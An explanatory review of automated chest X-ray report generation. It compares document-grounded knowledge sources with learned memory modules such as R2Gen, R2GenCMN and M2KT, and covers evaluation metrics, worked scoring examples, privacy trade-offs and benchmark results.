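# Real clinical documents or learned knowledge modules as the source of knowledge in automated radiology reporting

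## How report generators work and where their knowledge comes from

Automated radiology reporting uses computer programs to write the report that goes with a medical image. Normally a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting such images, dictates the report, and the doctor who ordered the exam acts on it. The usual argument for automation is workload. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure that 97% of UK imaging departments say they cannot keep up with demand. Most of the research concerns chest X-rays, because the large collections of images with reports available to researchers are mostly chest X-rays.

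A report generator needs medical knowledge as well as an image, and researchers disagree over where that knowledge should come from. While writing a report, a document-grounded system receives text or facts that a person can also read and check, such as the patient's earlier reports. Other designs add a learned knowledge module, a part of the network that stores knowledge from training as numbers and uses no readable document during writing.

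### What a report contains

Radiologists have no universally agreed format for reports. The European Society of Radiology recommends a summary of the referral, a description of the technique, the findings and a conclusion. Many chest X-ray reports use a similar format with four sections. The indication gives the reason for the exam. The comparison lists earlier exams the radiologist looked at. The findings describe what is visible, both normal and abnormal, and the impression gives a short diagnosis or a ranked list of possible ones.

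Generators write the findings, the impression or both. The indication and comparison sections contain information the radiologist had before describing the image, but many generators don't receive either section.

### From image to text

Most generators have two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the image into numbers. In a widely used design from 2020, R2Gen, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer*, introduced, an image network represents each patch of the X-ray as a list of 2,048 numbers. The decoder then produces the report one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

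p(report | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | word 1, image) × p(word 3 | words 1 and 2, image) × …

The decoder connects words to image patches through attention, which is a weighted average. For each new word, the network computes a score for every patch, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the patches in those proportions. If three patches score 2, 0 and 0, the standard conversion (the softmax function) puts about 79% of the weight on the first patch and splits the remaining 21% evenly between the other two. The network learns how to compute the scores during training.

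During training, the network processes images together with the reports that radiologists wrote for them. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (Guo, Tahir and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training penalty for each word as the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The penalty ignores what a word means for the patient. In "there is no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall), a poor guess at "no" adds the same penalty as an equally poor guess at "there".

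Newer systems keep the same basic design but use a much larger decoder. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which an adapter converts the encoder's output into "visual tokens" that a large language model can process alongside ordinary text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Since its input already includes text, adding a document is technically easy.

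### Why the image is not enough

Some of a report's wording is convention. For the same image, one radiologist might write that the lungs are clear and another that there is no focal consolidation. Chen and colleagues call radiology reports highly patterned, with the same phrases appearing together across similar images. A decoder has to learn this phrasing from other reports because the image doesn't determine it. Relying on reports has a drawback, because most sentences in most reports describe normal anatomy, and Sloan and colleagues warn that the few sentences about an abnormality can get lost among them.

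Rare diseases are harder for report generators because the network has few examples to learn from. A lesion may also fill so little of the image that a normal and an abnormal X-ray look nearly the same. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Of the training exams, 40% are positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 2.4% for pneumonia, and 1.3% for the group of less common disorders of the lung's lining. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) reports a strong correlation between how common a disease was in the training data and how often the generator was right when it asserted that disease. Pneumonia is also difficult because diagnosing it depends partly on the patient's symptoms. Irvin and colleagues point out that it is a clinical diagnosis, and they used the label for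 images that merely suggest infection.

The third gap is time, because a statement such as "The effusion has decreased" compares two exams and no single image can justify it. Radiologists can make such statements because they have more than the current image. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that radiologists at the Boston hospital that supplied the field's largest dataset had the reason for each exam and a summary of the patient's condition, and could view earlier images alongside the current ones. A network trained on their reports with only the current image still learns to write comparisons, a fault that *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) documents in three different generators. Some current products take this additional information as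 input. Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can draft from images, earlier exams and clinical context together.

### Sources of knowledge, from most to least readable

| Source | What the generator has | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | The same patient's documents: reason for the exam, history, vital signs, medicines, earlier reports | The documents, which concern this patient |
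| Retrieved reports | Stored reports on other patients whose cases resemble this one | The documents, which concern somebody else |
| Knowledge written by experts | General facts, such as which signs go with which disease | The entries, which concern no patient in particular |
| Learned knowledge module | A separate block of numbers that training has adjusted | Nothing directly |
| General weights of the model | All the other numbers in the network | Nothing directly |

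Every report generator relies on knowledge stored in its weights. Even a generator that receives a full patient record uses its weights to interpret the record and the image and to choose each word, and it can write a sentence that has no basis in any document it received. The dispute is therefore over what should supplement the weights.

The bottom two rows differ in engineering. A module such as a memory network, a matrix whose rows the program looks up and blends as it writes, is a distinct component, so designers can enlarge or remove it and measure the difference. They cannot easily do this with knowledge spread over the whole network. The module's contents are no easier to read, however. Even if designers fill the module from real reports, it holds only numbers by the time the program writes, so it counts as learned knowledge rather than as a set of documents.

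### The two main datasets

MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from 227,835 exams of 65,379 patients, all from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Patients had about three and a half exams each on average, so researchers can test whether an earlier report helps. The dataset is an imperfect fit for document-grounded systems because Johnson and colleagues removed the clinical information that hospital software had imported into each report and kept the text that the radiologist wrote. Anyone who wants vital signs or medicines has to link the images to other hospital data. Chen and colleagues count only 5,159 images from 293 patients in the official test set.

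IU X-Ray, from Indiana University, is far smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports. (Some papers give 8,121 and 3,996, which are the numbers originally collected, according to *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*.) It has only one exam per patient, so it cannot be used to test whether a prior report helps. All the patients are outpatients, so it contains few of the tubes and bedside X-rays that are routine in hospitals. Sloan and colleagues add that its small size makes results vary. Both datasets are still standard, and *REVA-PO* (2026), a recent method for training report generators, uses both.

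### How researchers score a report

The oldest of the common scores, BLEU, comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it as a measure of closeness to a human reference. It counts what fraction of the single words in the generated text also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A word or run earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, which stops a program from scoring well by repetition. With p₁ to p₄ for the four fractions, c for the length of the generated text and r for that of the reference,

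BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where B = 1 if c ≥ r, and B = e^(1 − r/c) if the text is shorter.

Clinical F1 compares the findings in the generated and reference reports and ignores their wording. It depends on a labeler, a program that checks a report for 14 entries: 12 abnormalities, support devices such as tubes, and "no finding". The CheXpert labeler of Irvin and colleagues searches for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then applies grammatical rules to mark each entry positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Researchers run it on both reports and usually count positive as 1 and everything else as 0, as in *REVA-PO*. Precision is the share of the generated report's positives that are also positive in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's positives that are also positive in the generated report, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).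 Micro-F1 pools the counts for all entries, so common findings dominate and a good score can hide a complete failure on rare ones. Macro-F1 computes a score for each entry and then averages the scores, which gives a rare finding the same weight as a common one (*Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, 2026).

Labelers also make mistakes. The CheXpert rules label "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a neural network and tested both on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. Agreement with a radiologist's labels, also measured by F1, was 0.743 for the rules and 0.798 for the network, compared with 0.805 for a second radiologist. These are averages, and scores varied widely by finding, with 0.940 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) but 0.664 for lung lesions. Small differences in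 clinical F1 on uncommon findings may come from the labeler.

RadGraph F1 is more detailed than the 14 labels and, unlike them, can register that a finding is on the wrong side of the chest. It uses the scheme from *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), in which a trained network marks each anatomical term and each observation in a report, and tags each observation as present, uncertain or absent. The network also marks three relations: one observation suggests another, an observation has a location, or one term modifies another. The score is commonly the average of two F1 values, one for matching terms and one for matching relations.

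### A worked example

Suppose the radiologist's report reads "Heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. There is a small right pneumothorax." A generator writes "Heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." The generated report is correct about the heart and the effusion, but this matters much less than the fact that it wrongly rules out a pneumothorax, which may need urgent treatment.

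With punctuation removed and each report read as a single sequence of words, 12 of the 13 generated words match the reference. The second "no" doesn't count because the reference has only one. For sequences of two, three and four words, the matches are 10 of 12, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10. The generated text is two words shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty B is about 0.86 and the BLEU score is 0.72, which is very high for this field.

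Clinical F1 is 0 because the only positive entry is pneumothorax in the reference and "no finding" in the generated report.

A second generated report reads: "Small pneumothorax on the right. No effusion. Normal heart size." Everything in it is correct, but it shares no sequence of three or four words with the reference. Two of the four fractions are therefore zero, which makes the BLEU score zero.

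| | Pneumothorax denied, familiar wording | Pneumothorax reported, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0 |
| Clinical F1 | 0 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 (marked by hand) | about 0.73 | about 0.91 |

RadGraph F1 ranks the two reports correctly but still gives the dangerous one a respectable score, because every correct remark about a normal heart counts as much as the pneumothorax. The same problem occurs in real evaluations, which average scores over thousands of reports. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that text-similarity scores can be high for fluent reports that leave out qualifiers or swap left and right. One useful precaution is to compare a model with baselines that ignore the image. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* includes such baselines, among them one that always outputs the same normal report. An improvement in BLEU that such a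 baseline could match is not evidence of medical knowledge.

### Kinds of error, and two different virtues

The first report in the example contains an omission, because it leaves out a finding that is in the reference. An unsupported finding, which many papers call a hallucination, is one that the generated report asserts but neither the image nor the reference supports, such as an effusion in a patient without one. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of six models on 856 chest X-rays, uses CheXpert labels to count both kinds of error. It does not count a finding as fabricated if the radiologist was unsure of it, and it counts omissions only for findings that the labels confirm as positive. The reference itself can be wrong. Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3–5% for radiologists' own reports, so an "unsupported" finding is sometimes one that the radiologist missed.

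Unsupported comparisons need to be evaluated separately because they can be true. Suppose a generator receives a single image and writes "unchanged", and the radiologist, who also had last week's X-ray, wrote "unchanged" too. The two reports agree, but the generator had no basis for its statement. RadGraph F1 may even give it credit, since its scheme treats words such as "increased" as observations. To catch this error, an evaluator has to check the generator's input as well as the reference report.

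That case shows the difference between reliability and transparency. A report is reliable if its statements are true, and transparent if a reader can see why the program made them. The part of transparency that matters most in this dispute is traceability, the ability to find the source of a particular statement. A learned module could in principle make a generator very reliable without explaining any of its sentences. A document-grounded system could copy a false sentence from another patient's report, but if it displays that report next to the sentence, a reader who checks it can see where the error came from.

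Attention maps show which image patches the network weighted as it produced a word. Researchers often present them as explanations, but Mehmood and colleagues caution that such maps do not by themselves demonstrate faithful reasoning. The same caution applies to a document shown on the screen. The reader can check the sentence against it, which is valuable in a clinic, but the program may have written the sentence from its learned weights alone.

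## The case for memory networks and trainable knowledge bases

Chen and colleagues designed R2Gen to learn by itself which phrases go together in radiology reports, such as "The lungs are clear bilaterally" and "no evidence of focal consolidation". For earlier systems, people had often supplied this knowledge by hand. HRGR, a 2018 system, used template sentences that its designers had selected from the training reports. Other systems used a knowledge graph, a set of medical terms and the links between them that people drew up in advance.

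Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Radiology Report Generation with a Learned Knowledge Base and Multi-modal Alignment*, object that someone has to build the templates or knowledge graph before training can start, and rebuild them when the system moves on to other diseases. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-based Cross-modal Semantic Alignment Network for Radiology Report Generation*, raise the same objection to disease labels, which radiologists may have to reassign whenever the dataset or the list of diseases changes. Chen and colleagues concede that an earlier team got comparable results from a simple retrieval method, but object that it requires preparing a large database. A learned knowledge module needs only images and their reports, which every radiology department already has.

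This is a good argument about phrasing. A template list for chest X-rays is useless for knee scans, whereas a memory network could be retrained on knee reports. It is weaker as an argument about medical facts. Reports record what radiologists chose to mention, so a module can learn that two statements often occur together but not that one explains the other. A knowledge graph can also include a disease that is too rare in the training reports for a module to learn.

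Three designs from the early 2020s, R2Gen, R2GenCMN and M2KT, put the idea into practice. Recent papers such as *RIHA* (2026) include them mainly as baselines, but they are still the clearest examples of what a learned memory does, because each adds a single identifiable part to a small network.

### R2Gen: a memory of the report in progress

R2Gen's memory is a matrix with three rows of 512 numbers each, and the program rewrites it after every word. Suppose the decoder has just written a word. The program takes the old matrix, Mₜ₋₁, and the list of numbers that represents the new word, yₜ₋₁, and stacks them into a matrix with four rows. Each row of the old memory then scores all four rows and blends them by attention:

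Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where Q = Mₜ₋₁W_q, K = [Mₜ₋₁; yₜ₋₁]W_k and V = [Mₜ₋₁; yₜ₋₁]W_v

Training sets the three weight matrices W, and d is the length of the lists in K. A small network f turns the blend into a candidate for the new memory:

M̃ₜ = f(Z + Mₜ₋₁) + Z + Mₜ₋₁

The program doesn't simply swap the old matrix for the candidate. Over a long report, repeated updates of that kind can make the training signal vanish or explode, so two gates control how much changes. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate to let in:

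Mₜ = σ(Gᶠ) ⊙ Mₜ₋₁ + σ(Gⁱ) ⊙ tanh(M̃ₜ)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Both gates depend on the latest word and the old memory. The forget gate, for instance, is Gᶠ = Yₜ₋₁Wᶠ + tanh(Mₜ₋₁)Uᶠ, where Y is the word's list of numbers copied into every row and Wᶠ and Uᶠ are trained weights. If one entry of the memory matrix has an old value of 0.5 and a candidate value of −0.4 after tanh, a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.2 give a new value of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.37.

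The memory then has to influence the next word, and it does so through layer normalization. This is a routine step in which a decoder subtracts the mean μ from its internal numbers r, divides by their standard deviation v, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β. An ordinary decoder uses the same γ and β for every word once training ends. R2Gen strings the three memory rows into one list mₜ and uses two small networks to compute corrections from it:

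output = (γ + f₁(mₜ)) ⊙ (r − μ)/v + (β + f₂(mₜ))

For example, after "the lungs are clear", the corrections could strengthen the internal signals that lead to "no pleural effusion". Chen and colleagues chose this method because it lets the memory influence the decoder while affecting few of its other parameters.

"Memory" is a slightly misleading name for this matrix, which tracks the report that the program is currently writing. Only the trained weights that govern its updates carry over from one patient to the next. Yang and colleagues' main criticism of R2Gen is that its memory draws on words the program has already generated, and they wanted one that draws on entire reports by radiologists.

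### R2GenCMN: a shared table of 2,048 vectors

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-modal Memory Networks for Radiology Report Generation*, built something closer to a permanent store. They wanted a network to learn which words in a report belong to which region of the image, since nobody has marked these correspondences. They gave it a matrix of 2,048 memory vectors, each made of 512 numbers that start out random and change during training. The network looks up vectors in this matrix for both image patches and words, so both kinds of input are represented using the same set of vectors.

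A lookup starts with a query q, which the program computes from a patch or a word. The program also converts each memory vector mᵢ into a key kᵢ = mᵢW_k and a value vᵢ = mᵢW_v. It then computes

score of vector i = q · kᵢ / √d

and keeps the 32 vectors with the highest scores. A softmax turns those 32 scores into weights, and the response is the weighted sum of the 32 values.

A toy version can be worked by hand. Suppose there are four memory vectors, of which the program keeps two. Each vector has four numbers, so the divisor √d is 2. Suppose also that the query is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the W matrices leave everything unchanged.

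| Memory vector | Product with the query | Score | Kept? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | Yes | 0.73 |
| B = (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.27 |
| C = (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| D = (−1, 0, 0, 2) | −2 | −1 | No | 0 |

The weight on A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The response is 0.73 × A + 0.27 × B, or about (1.46, 1.00, 0.54, 0.27). Without the cut-off, A's weight would have been 0.64 and even D would have contributed 3%.

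R2GenCMN runs eight such lookups in parallel, each with its own W matrices, for every image patch and every word generated so far. The encoder takes the responses to the patches as input, and the decoder takes the responses to the words. In one example that Chen, Shen and colleagues plotted, the lookups for the word "lung" and the lung region of the image used similar memory vectors, as intended, though the vectors have no labels.

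### M2KT: a matrix filled from reports, then frozen

Yang and colleagues fill their matrix directly from the training reports, so it is a trainable knowledge base. On MIMIC-CXR their best version has 60 rows. The matrix starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At each training step, a text encoder turns the words of the radiologist's report into lists of numbers, T. The rows of the matrix act as queries and the words as the material to blend:

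ΔMₜ = attention(Mₜ₋₁, T)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Norm(ΔMₜ)

In these formulas t counts training steps, whereas in R2Gen it counts words. Norm is again layer normalization, which puts each addition on a standard scale. The rule has no forget gate, so the final matrix is the starting matrix plus every addition from training.

The matrix stops changing when training ends. To write a report, the program averages the features of the image patches into one list of numbers, queries the matrix with it, and passes the result to the decoder along with the patch features. It uses no report text at this stage. The lookup is also coarser than R2GenCMN's, because the program makes one query for the whole image, while R2GenCMN makes one per patch.

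Yang and colleagues train the knowledge base alongside two other tasks. One pulls the features of an image towards those of its own report and away from those of other reports. The other trains the image encoder to predict the disease labels that the CheXpert labeler extracts. Yang and colleagues say that their knowledge base needs no manual labor. This is true of the matrix, but the labeler depends on phrase lists that radiologists compiled for chest X-rays, so the complete system would be harder to adapt to another body part than the matrix alone.

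The paper's two example reports show both the appeal and the danger of learned patterns. Both contain the sentence "the monitoring and support devices are in constant position", which Yang and colleagues credit to a template in the knowledge base. In both cases the radiologist also reported that the devices had not moved. But M2KT receives only the current images, which can't show whether the devices have moved. In the first example, M2KT also describes the fluid around both lungs as unchanged, while the radiologist's report describes it as increasing.

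### How much the memories added

R2Gen and R2GenCMN share the same baseline, a plain three-layer network with no memory, so their results on MIMIC-CXR fit in one table. Precision, recall and clinical F1 are each averaged over the CheXpert labels, so the F1 column doesn't exactly match the F1 calculated from the other two columns.

| Network | Precision | Recall | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.331 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
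| R2Gen's memory, attached only at the decoder's output | 0.325 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| R2Gen | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.276 |
| Separate memories for images and words | 0.322 | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| R2GenCMN | 0.334 | 0.275 | 0.278 |

Both designs raise F1 by about 0.05, and the gain depends a good deal on how the memory connects to the rest of the network. R2Gen gets less than half of its gain if the memory feeds only into the output. In R2GenCMN, two separate memories produce most of the improvement, and sharing a single memory between images and words adds the last 0.017.

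Almost all of the gain is in recall. The generators reported more of the abnormalities that the radiologists had reported, but their positive statements were no more likely to be right than before. The F1 score does not show the resulting increase in wrong positive statements. If the averages applied to a single pool of 100 abnormalities reported by radiologists, the plain network would find about 22 of them and make about 45 wrong positive statements, while R2Gen would find about 27 and make about 55 wrong ones. This calculation is rough because the real figures vary by label, but if precision stays at a third, each extra correct finding comes with about two unsupported ones.

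Length may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that R2Gen wrote longer reports than the plain network, closer in length to those of radiologists, and longer reports have more room for findings of every kind. The memory did not solve the problem of rare findings. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) appeared in 6.3% of the radiologists' test reports but only 2.9% of R2Gen's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to imbalance in the training data, where the figure was 3.9%, and liken the result to majority voting.

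Later measurements also suggest that omission is the main weakness. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored several generators with GREEN, an automatic evaluator that counts clinically significant errors by type. On MIMIC-CXR, R2Gen averaged 1.3 false findings and 3.1 missed findings per report, and R2GenCMN averaged 1.4 and 3.0.

The baseline was also low. On the same data, Chen and colleagues tested ATT2IN, a 2017 method for captioning ordinary photographs, and it reached a clinical F1 of 0.249 with no memory of this kind. The full R2Gen beats ATT2IN by 0.027, compared with 0.048 for the baseline.

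M2KT scores far better, with a precision of 0.420, a recall of 0.339 and an F1 of 0.352. Unlike the other two designs, it improved precision as well as recall. However, Yang and colleagues report only text-overlap scores in their ablations, so we can't tell how much of this improvement is due to the matrix. An obvious alternative is one of the additional training tasks, which teaches the image encoder to predict CheXpert labels, the same labels that clinical F1 compares. On MIMIC-CXR, the full system has a BLEU score of 0.111, compared with 0.091 without the knowledge base and 0.099 without the two additional tasks, so both parts improve the wording, and the knowledge base improves it more.

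### How big should a memory be?

All three teams varied the size of the memory and measured the effect only with text-overlap scores, so the results reflect wording more than clinical accuracy.

R2Gen's single-word BLEU score rose from 0.350 with one memory row to 0.360 with three, then fell to 0.354 with four. Chen and colleagues conclude that too large a memory brings in redundant information, but the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. Their main results, which average five runs, give the three-row version 0.353. That is 0.007 below the other score for the same design, and the whole range they attribute to memory size is only 0.010.

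Adding a memory row to R2Gen also enlarges the model by about 4.7 million parameters, although the row itself holds only 512 numbers. This is because the decoder has nine normalization steps with two correction networks at each, and every one of those networks must then take a longer input. R2GenCMN avoids this growth. Even with 4,096 memory vectors, it is only 3.34% larger than the plain network, so its gains are unlikely to come from size alone.

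R2GenCMN improved as its memory grew to about 1,000 vectors and then levelled off. Looking up 32 vectors at a time clearly worked best. Chen, Shen and colleagues suggest that training rarely updates some of the vectors in a very large matrix, and that lookups retrieving many vectors overwrite useful ones too often. Tao and colleagues found the same best values, 2,048 vectors and 32 per lookup, in a design of their own. An oversized memory did badly on the small IU X-Ray dataset, where their BLEU fell from 0.184 with 2,048 vectors to 0.133 with 4,096, slightly lower than with 512. M2KT follows the same pattern at a smaller scale, since its scores peaked at about 30 rows on IU X-Ray and were still rising at 60 on MIMIC-CXR.

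Later designers paid more attention to the memory's starting values. Tao and colleagues argue that random starting values, as in R2GenCMN, make training slower and the results more variable. When they reran R2GenCMN's published code on MIMIC-CXR, they got a BLEU score of 0.100, against 0.106 in the original paper. This difference is sizeable relative to the original gain over the plain network, which was 0.016. Their own system uses topics extracted from the training reports as the memory's starting rows, which raised BLEU from 0.097 to 0.102.

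*Cross-modal Prototype Driven Network for Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Bhalerao and He, 2022) takes a different approach with a system called XPRONET. An automatic labeler sorts the training cases by disease. For each disease, a clustering program groups cases with similar image and text features, and the average of each group becomes a starting row in the memory, which training then refines. This ties the memory's contents somewhat more closely to individual patients.

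### Does storing numbers protect patients?

A retrieval system has to store other patients' reports and consult them as it writes, and details from one patient's report can end up in another's. A system with a learned module can write without the training reports, so the hospital that installs it receives only numerical parameters.

The R2Gen, R2GenCMN and M2KT papers justify their methods on grounds of labor and accuracy and do not make this argument. It matters more in federated learning, where several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 486 medical imaging studies, describes one such system, Buffalo. Each hospital keeps its raw records and groups its image and text features into clusters. It then sends out the mean and standard deviation of each cluster, together with its trained weights.

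Keeping text out of the system removes the most direct way for it to leak. Whether this protects privacy well enough depends on how much information about any one patient the stored numbers retain, which varies by design.

In R2GenCMN, the memory rows start with random values and change slightly with each of many thousands of reports, so no row belongs to a particular patient. This is reassuring but doesn't guarantee privacy, because neural networks can memorize rare phrases and the decoder is trained on the same reports. None of the three original papers tests how much report text someone could recover from the trained model.

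Averaging patients' features, as XPRONET and Buffalo do, protects privacy when the group is large, because the mean of 5,000 patients' features reveals very little about any one of them. But if a cluster contains a single patient, the average is that patient's features, and a standard deviation of zero would reveal this. Patients with rare diseases are the most likely to end up in small clusters and are also the easiest to identify.

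The protection is weakest when a system stores one row per sentence. *Activating Associative Disease-Aware Vision Token Memory for LLM-Based X-ray Report Generation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, AM-MRG, which has two memory banks, one of encoded regions from training images and one of encoded sentences from training reports. Anyone can download its text encoder, Bio_ClinicalBERT. Someone who obtained the sentence bank could therefore encode a guess, such as a sentence about a named implant or an unusual operation, and check whether the bank contains a match, without having to turn the stored numbers back into words.

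A learned module also makes deletion harder. If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital with a text database can delete the report. In M2KT, each addition to the matrix depends on all the earlier ones, so the hospital can't cleanly subtract one patient, and the safe course is to retrain the system.

The privacy risk is modest in published research because MIMIC-CXR's curators removed identifying details before releasing the dataset. A hospital that trains a module on its own records would have to remove those details itself, and could then reasonably ask how much extra protection it gains by converting the records to numbers.

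### What became of learned memories

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to compare old and new designs on equal terms. They evaluated 30 existing generators on CheXpert Plus, a newer dataset of chest X-rays with reports. They scored every system against the complete findings section, whereas some published code cuts the reference reports short, which makes results hard to compare.

| System | Main addition to the basic design | Clinical F1 on CheXpert Plus |
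|---|---|---|
| M2KT | Trainable knowledge base | 0.058 |
| R2Gen | Relational memory | 0.181 |
| R2GenCMN | Shared memory matrix | 0.231 |
| XPRONET | Shared matrix that starts from patient averages | 0.259 |
| R2GenGPT | Large language model as decoder, no memory | 0.260 |
| MambaXray-VL-L | Language model and extensive pre-training, no memory | 0.335 |
| AM-MRG | Language model and two memory banks | 0.336 |
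| MambaXray-PRB-L | As MambaXray-VL-L, with written reasoning steps | 0.338 |

M2KT's score is surprisingly low after its 0.352 on MIMIC-CXR, and probably reflects a failed training run more than a flaw in the method. MSAT, an unrelated system in the same benchmark, has exactly the same precision and recall (0.044 and 0.142), as one would expect if both systems had collapsed into giving nearly every patient the same diagnoses. M2KT's BLEU score was still close to R2Gen's. The result does weaken the claim that a learned knowledge base is easy to move to new data, because training can fail even though nobody has to rebuild the knowledge base by hand.

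The results in the middle of the table show why the field moved on from memory matrices. R2GenGPT, which has no memory matrix and connects an image encoder to the general-purpose language model Llama 2, scores higher than R2Gen and R2GenCMN. A language model already trained on a vast amount of text has less need for a module that teaches it how sentences go together. XPRONET does as well as R2GenGPT with a small decoder, so a carefully prepared memory could still make up for a weaker language model.

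The top three systems on the benchmark perform almost equally well, although only AM-MRG uses memory banks and the two MambaXray models don't. AM-MRG builds directly on the older designs. A classifier picks out the image areas that suggest disease, then a Hopfield network, a form of lookup closely related to attention, finds similar entries in the two banks and passes the result to Llama 2. The MambaXray models rely on pre-training instead. Their image encoder first learns to predict the next patch of an X-ray from the previous ones, and then to match images with their reports, using 480,000 pairs for the PRB version. The same research group built all three systems and the benchmark, and may have tuned its own systems better than other people's. This affects the gap between the top three and the rest more than the comparison among the three. In that comparison, the memory banks seem to bring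 no advantage that pre-training can't match.

AM-MRG also continues the trade-off that began with R2Gen, missing fewer findings but reporting more false ones. On MIMIC-CXR, it missed 2.2 findings per report, compared with 3.1 for R2Gen, but reported 1.6 false findings, compared with 1.3.

So, at least in this benchmark, more knowledge in the model's general weights mainly replaced the memory module, and engineers can no longer run the kind of ablation they ran on the memory matrices.

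Learned memories are still used, but in narrower roles. Le and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to November 2026, found seven report generators that use stored reference vectors of this kind. Six of them use the vectors only internally, not to explain anything to the user. Some of the newer ones use the memory to reach a diagnosis before writing the report. Dia-LLaMA, which reports on chest CT scans, learns one normal and one abnormal vector for each disease, checks which of the two a scan resembles more, and adds the answer in words to the language model's instructions. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) pairs a learned summary with retrieved reports, and *Learnable Retrieval Enhanced Visual-Text Alignment and Fusion for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) makes the retrieval step itself trainable.

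The labor argument against documents is now much weaker. *AR-RRG* (2026) describes a generator with a "Template Bank", the kind of component that the designers of learned modules set out to avoid. But its entries are raw training reports that a program labels with the diseases they mention, so nobody has to pick out sentences by hand.

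## Expert knowledge written by people and expert tokens learned by the network

Papers on report generation use the word "expert" for two different things. Expert knowledge usually means something that people wrote down, such as a graph that links organs, findings and diseases. An expert token is a list of numbers inside the network that no doctor writes. The network learns it during training, much as it learns the rows of a memory matrix.

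### METransformer: several reports and a vote

*METransformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to imitate a consultation among several specialists about a difficult case. The network adds M expert tokens to the tokens that represent the image patches. In the encoder, each expert token gathers information from the patches and the other expert tokens through attention. In the decoder, each one rescales the features of the image and of the words written so far, and can set some of them to zero. Each token rescales differently, so the network writes M reports on the same image.

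Without further pressure, the tokens might all learn the same thing. Wang and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality loss to the training penalty:

L = (1/M) × ‖ZᵀZ − I‖²

Each column of Z is one expert token as it leaves the encoder, scaled to length 1. The product ZᵀZ is a table of cosine similarities, which are 1 for tokens pointing in the same direction and 0 for tokens at right angles. I is the table for tokens all at right angles to one another, and the squared bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. If three tokens have pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, each similarity appears twice in the table, and the loss is (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.04) / 3, or about 0.19.

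The program then has to choose one of the M reports. It gives report i the score

Sᵢ = sum of CIDEr(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all the other reports j

and outputs the report with the highest score. CIDEr, a measure that comes from image captioning, compares two texts by the words and short phrases they share, with more weight on those that occur in few reports. The winner is therefore the report that most resembles the others.

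A simplified vote with single words shows how this works. Suppose three tokens produce these reports:

- A: "Lungs clear. Heart normal."
- B: "Lungs clear. No effusion."
- C: "Heart normal. Small nodule."

Let "small" have a weight of 3, "nodule" a weight of 5 and every other word a weight of 1. The length of a report is the square root of the sum of its words' squared weights, which is 2 for A and B and 6 for C. The similarity of two reports is the sum of the squared weights of their shared words, divided by the product of the reports' lengths. A and B share two words of weight 1, so their similarity is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.50.

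| Report | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.17 | 0 | – | 0.17 |

Report A wins the vote. If the patient does have a nodule, the vote has discarded C, the only report that mentions it. Wang and colleagues chose CIDEr because it gives common words little weight and so should capture disease-related information better. That works when several reports mention the same rare finding. When only one does, the heavy weight on rare words lowers that report's score. With equal weights for all words, C would have tied with B instead of coming last.

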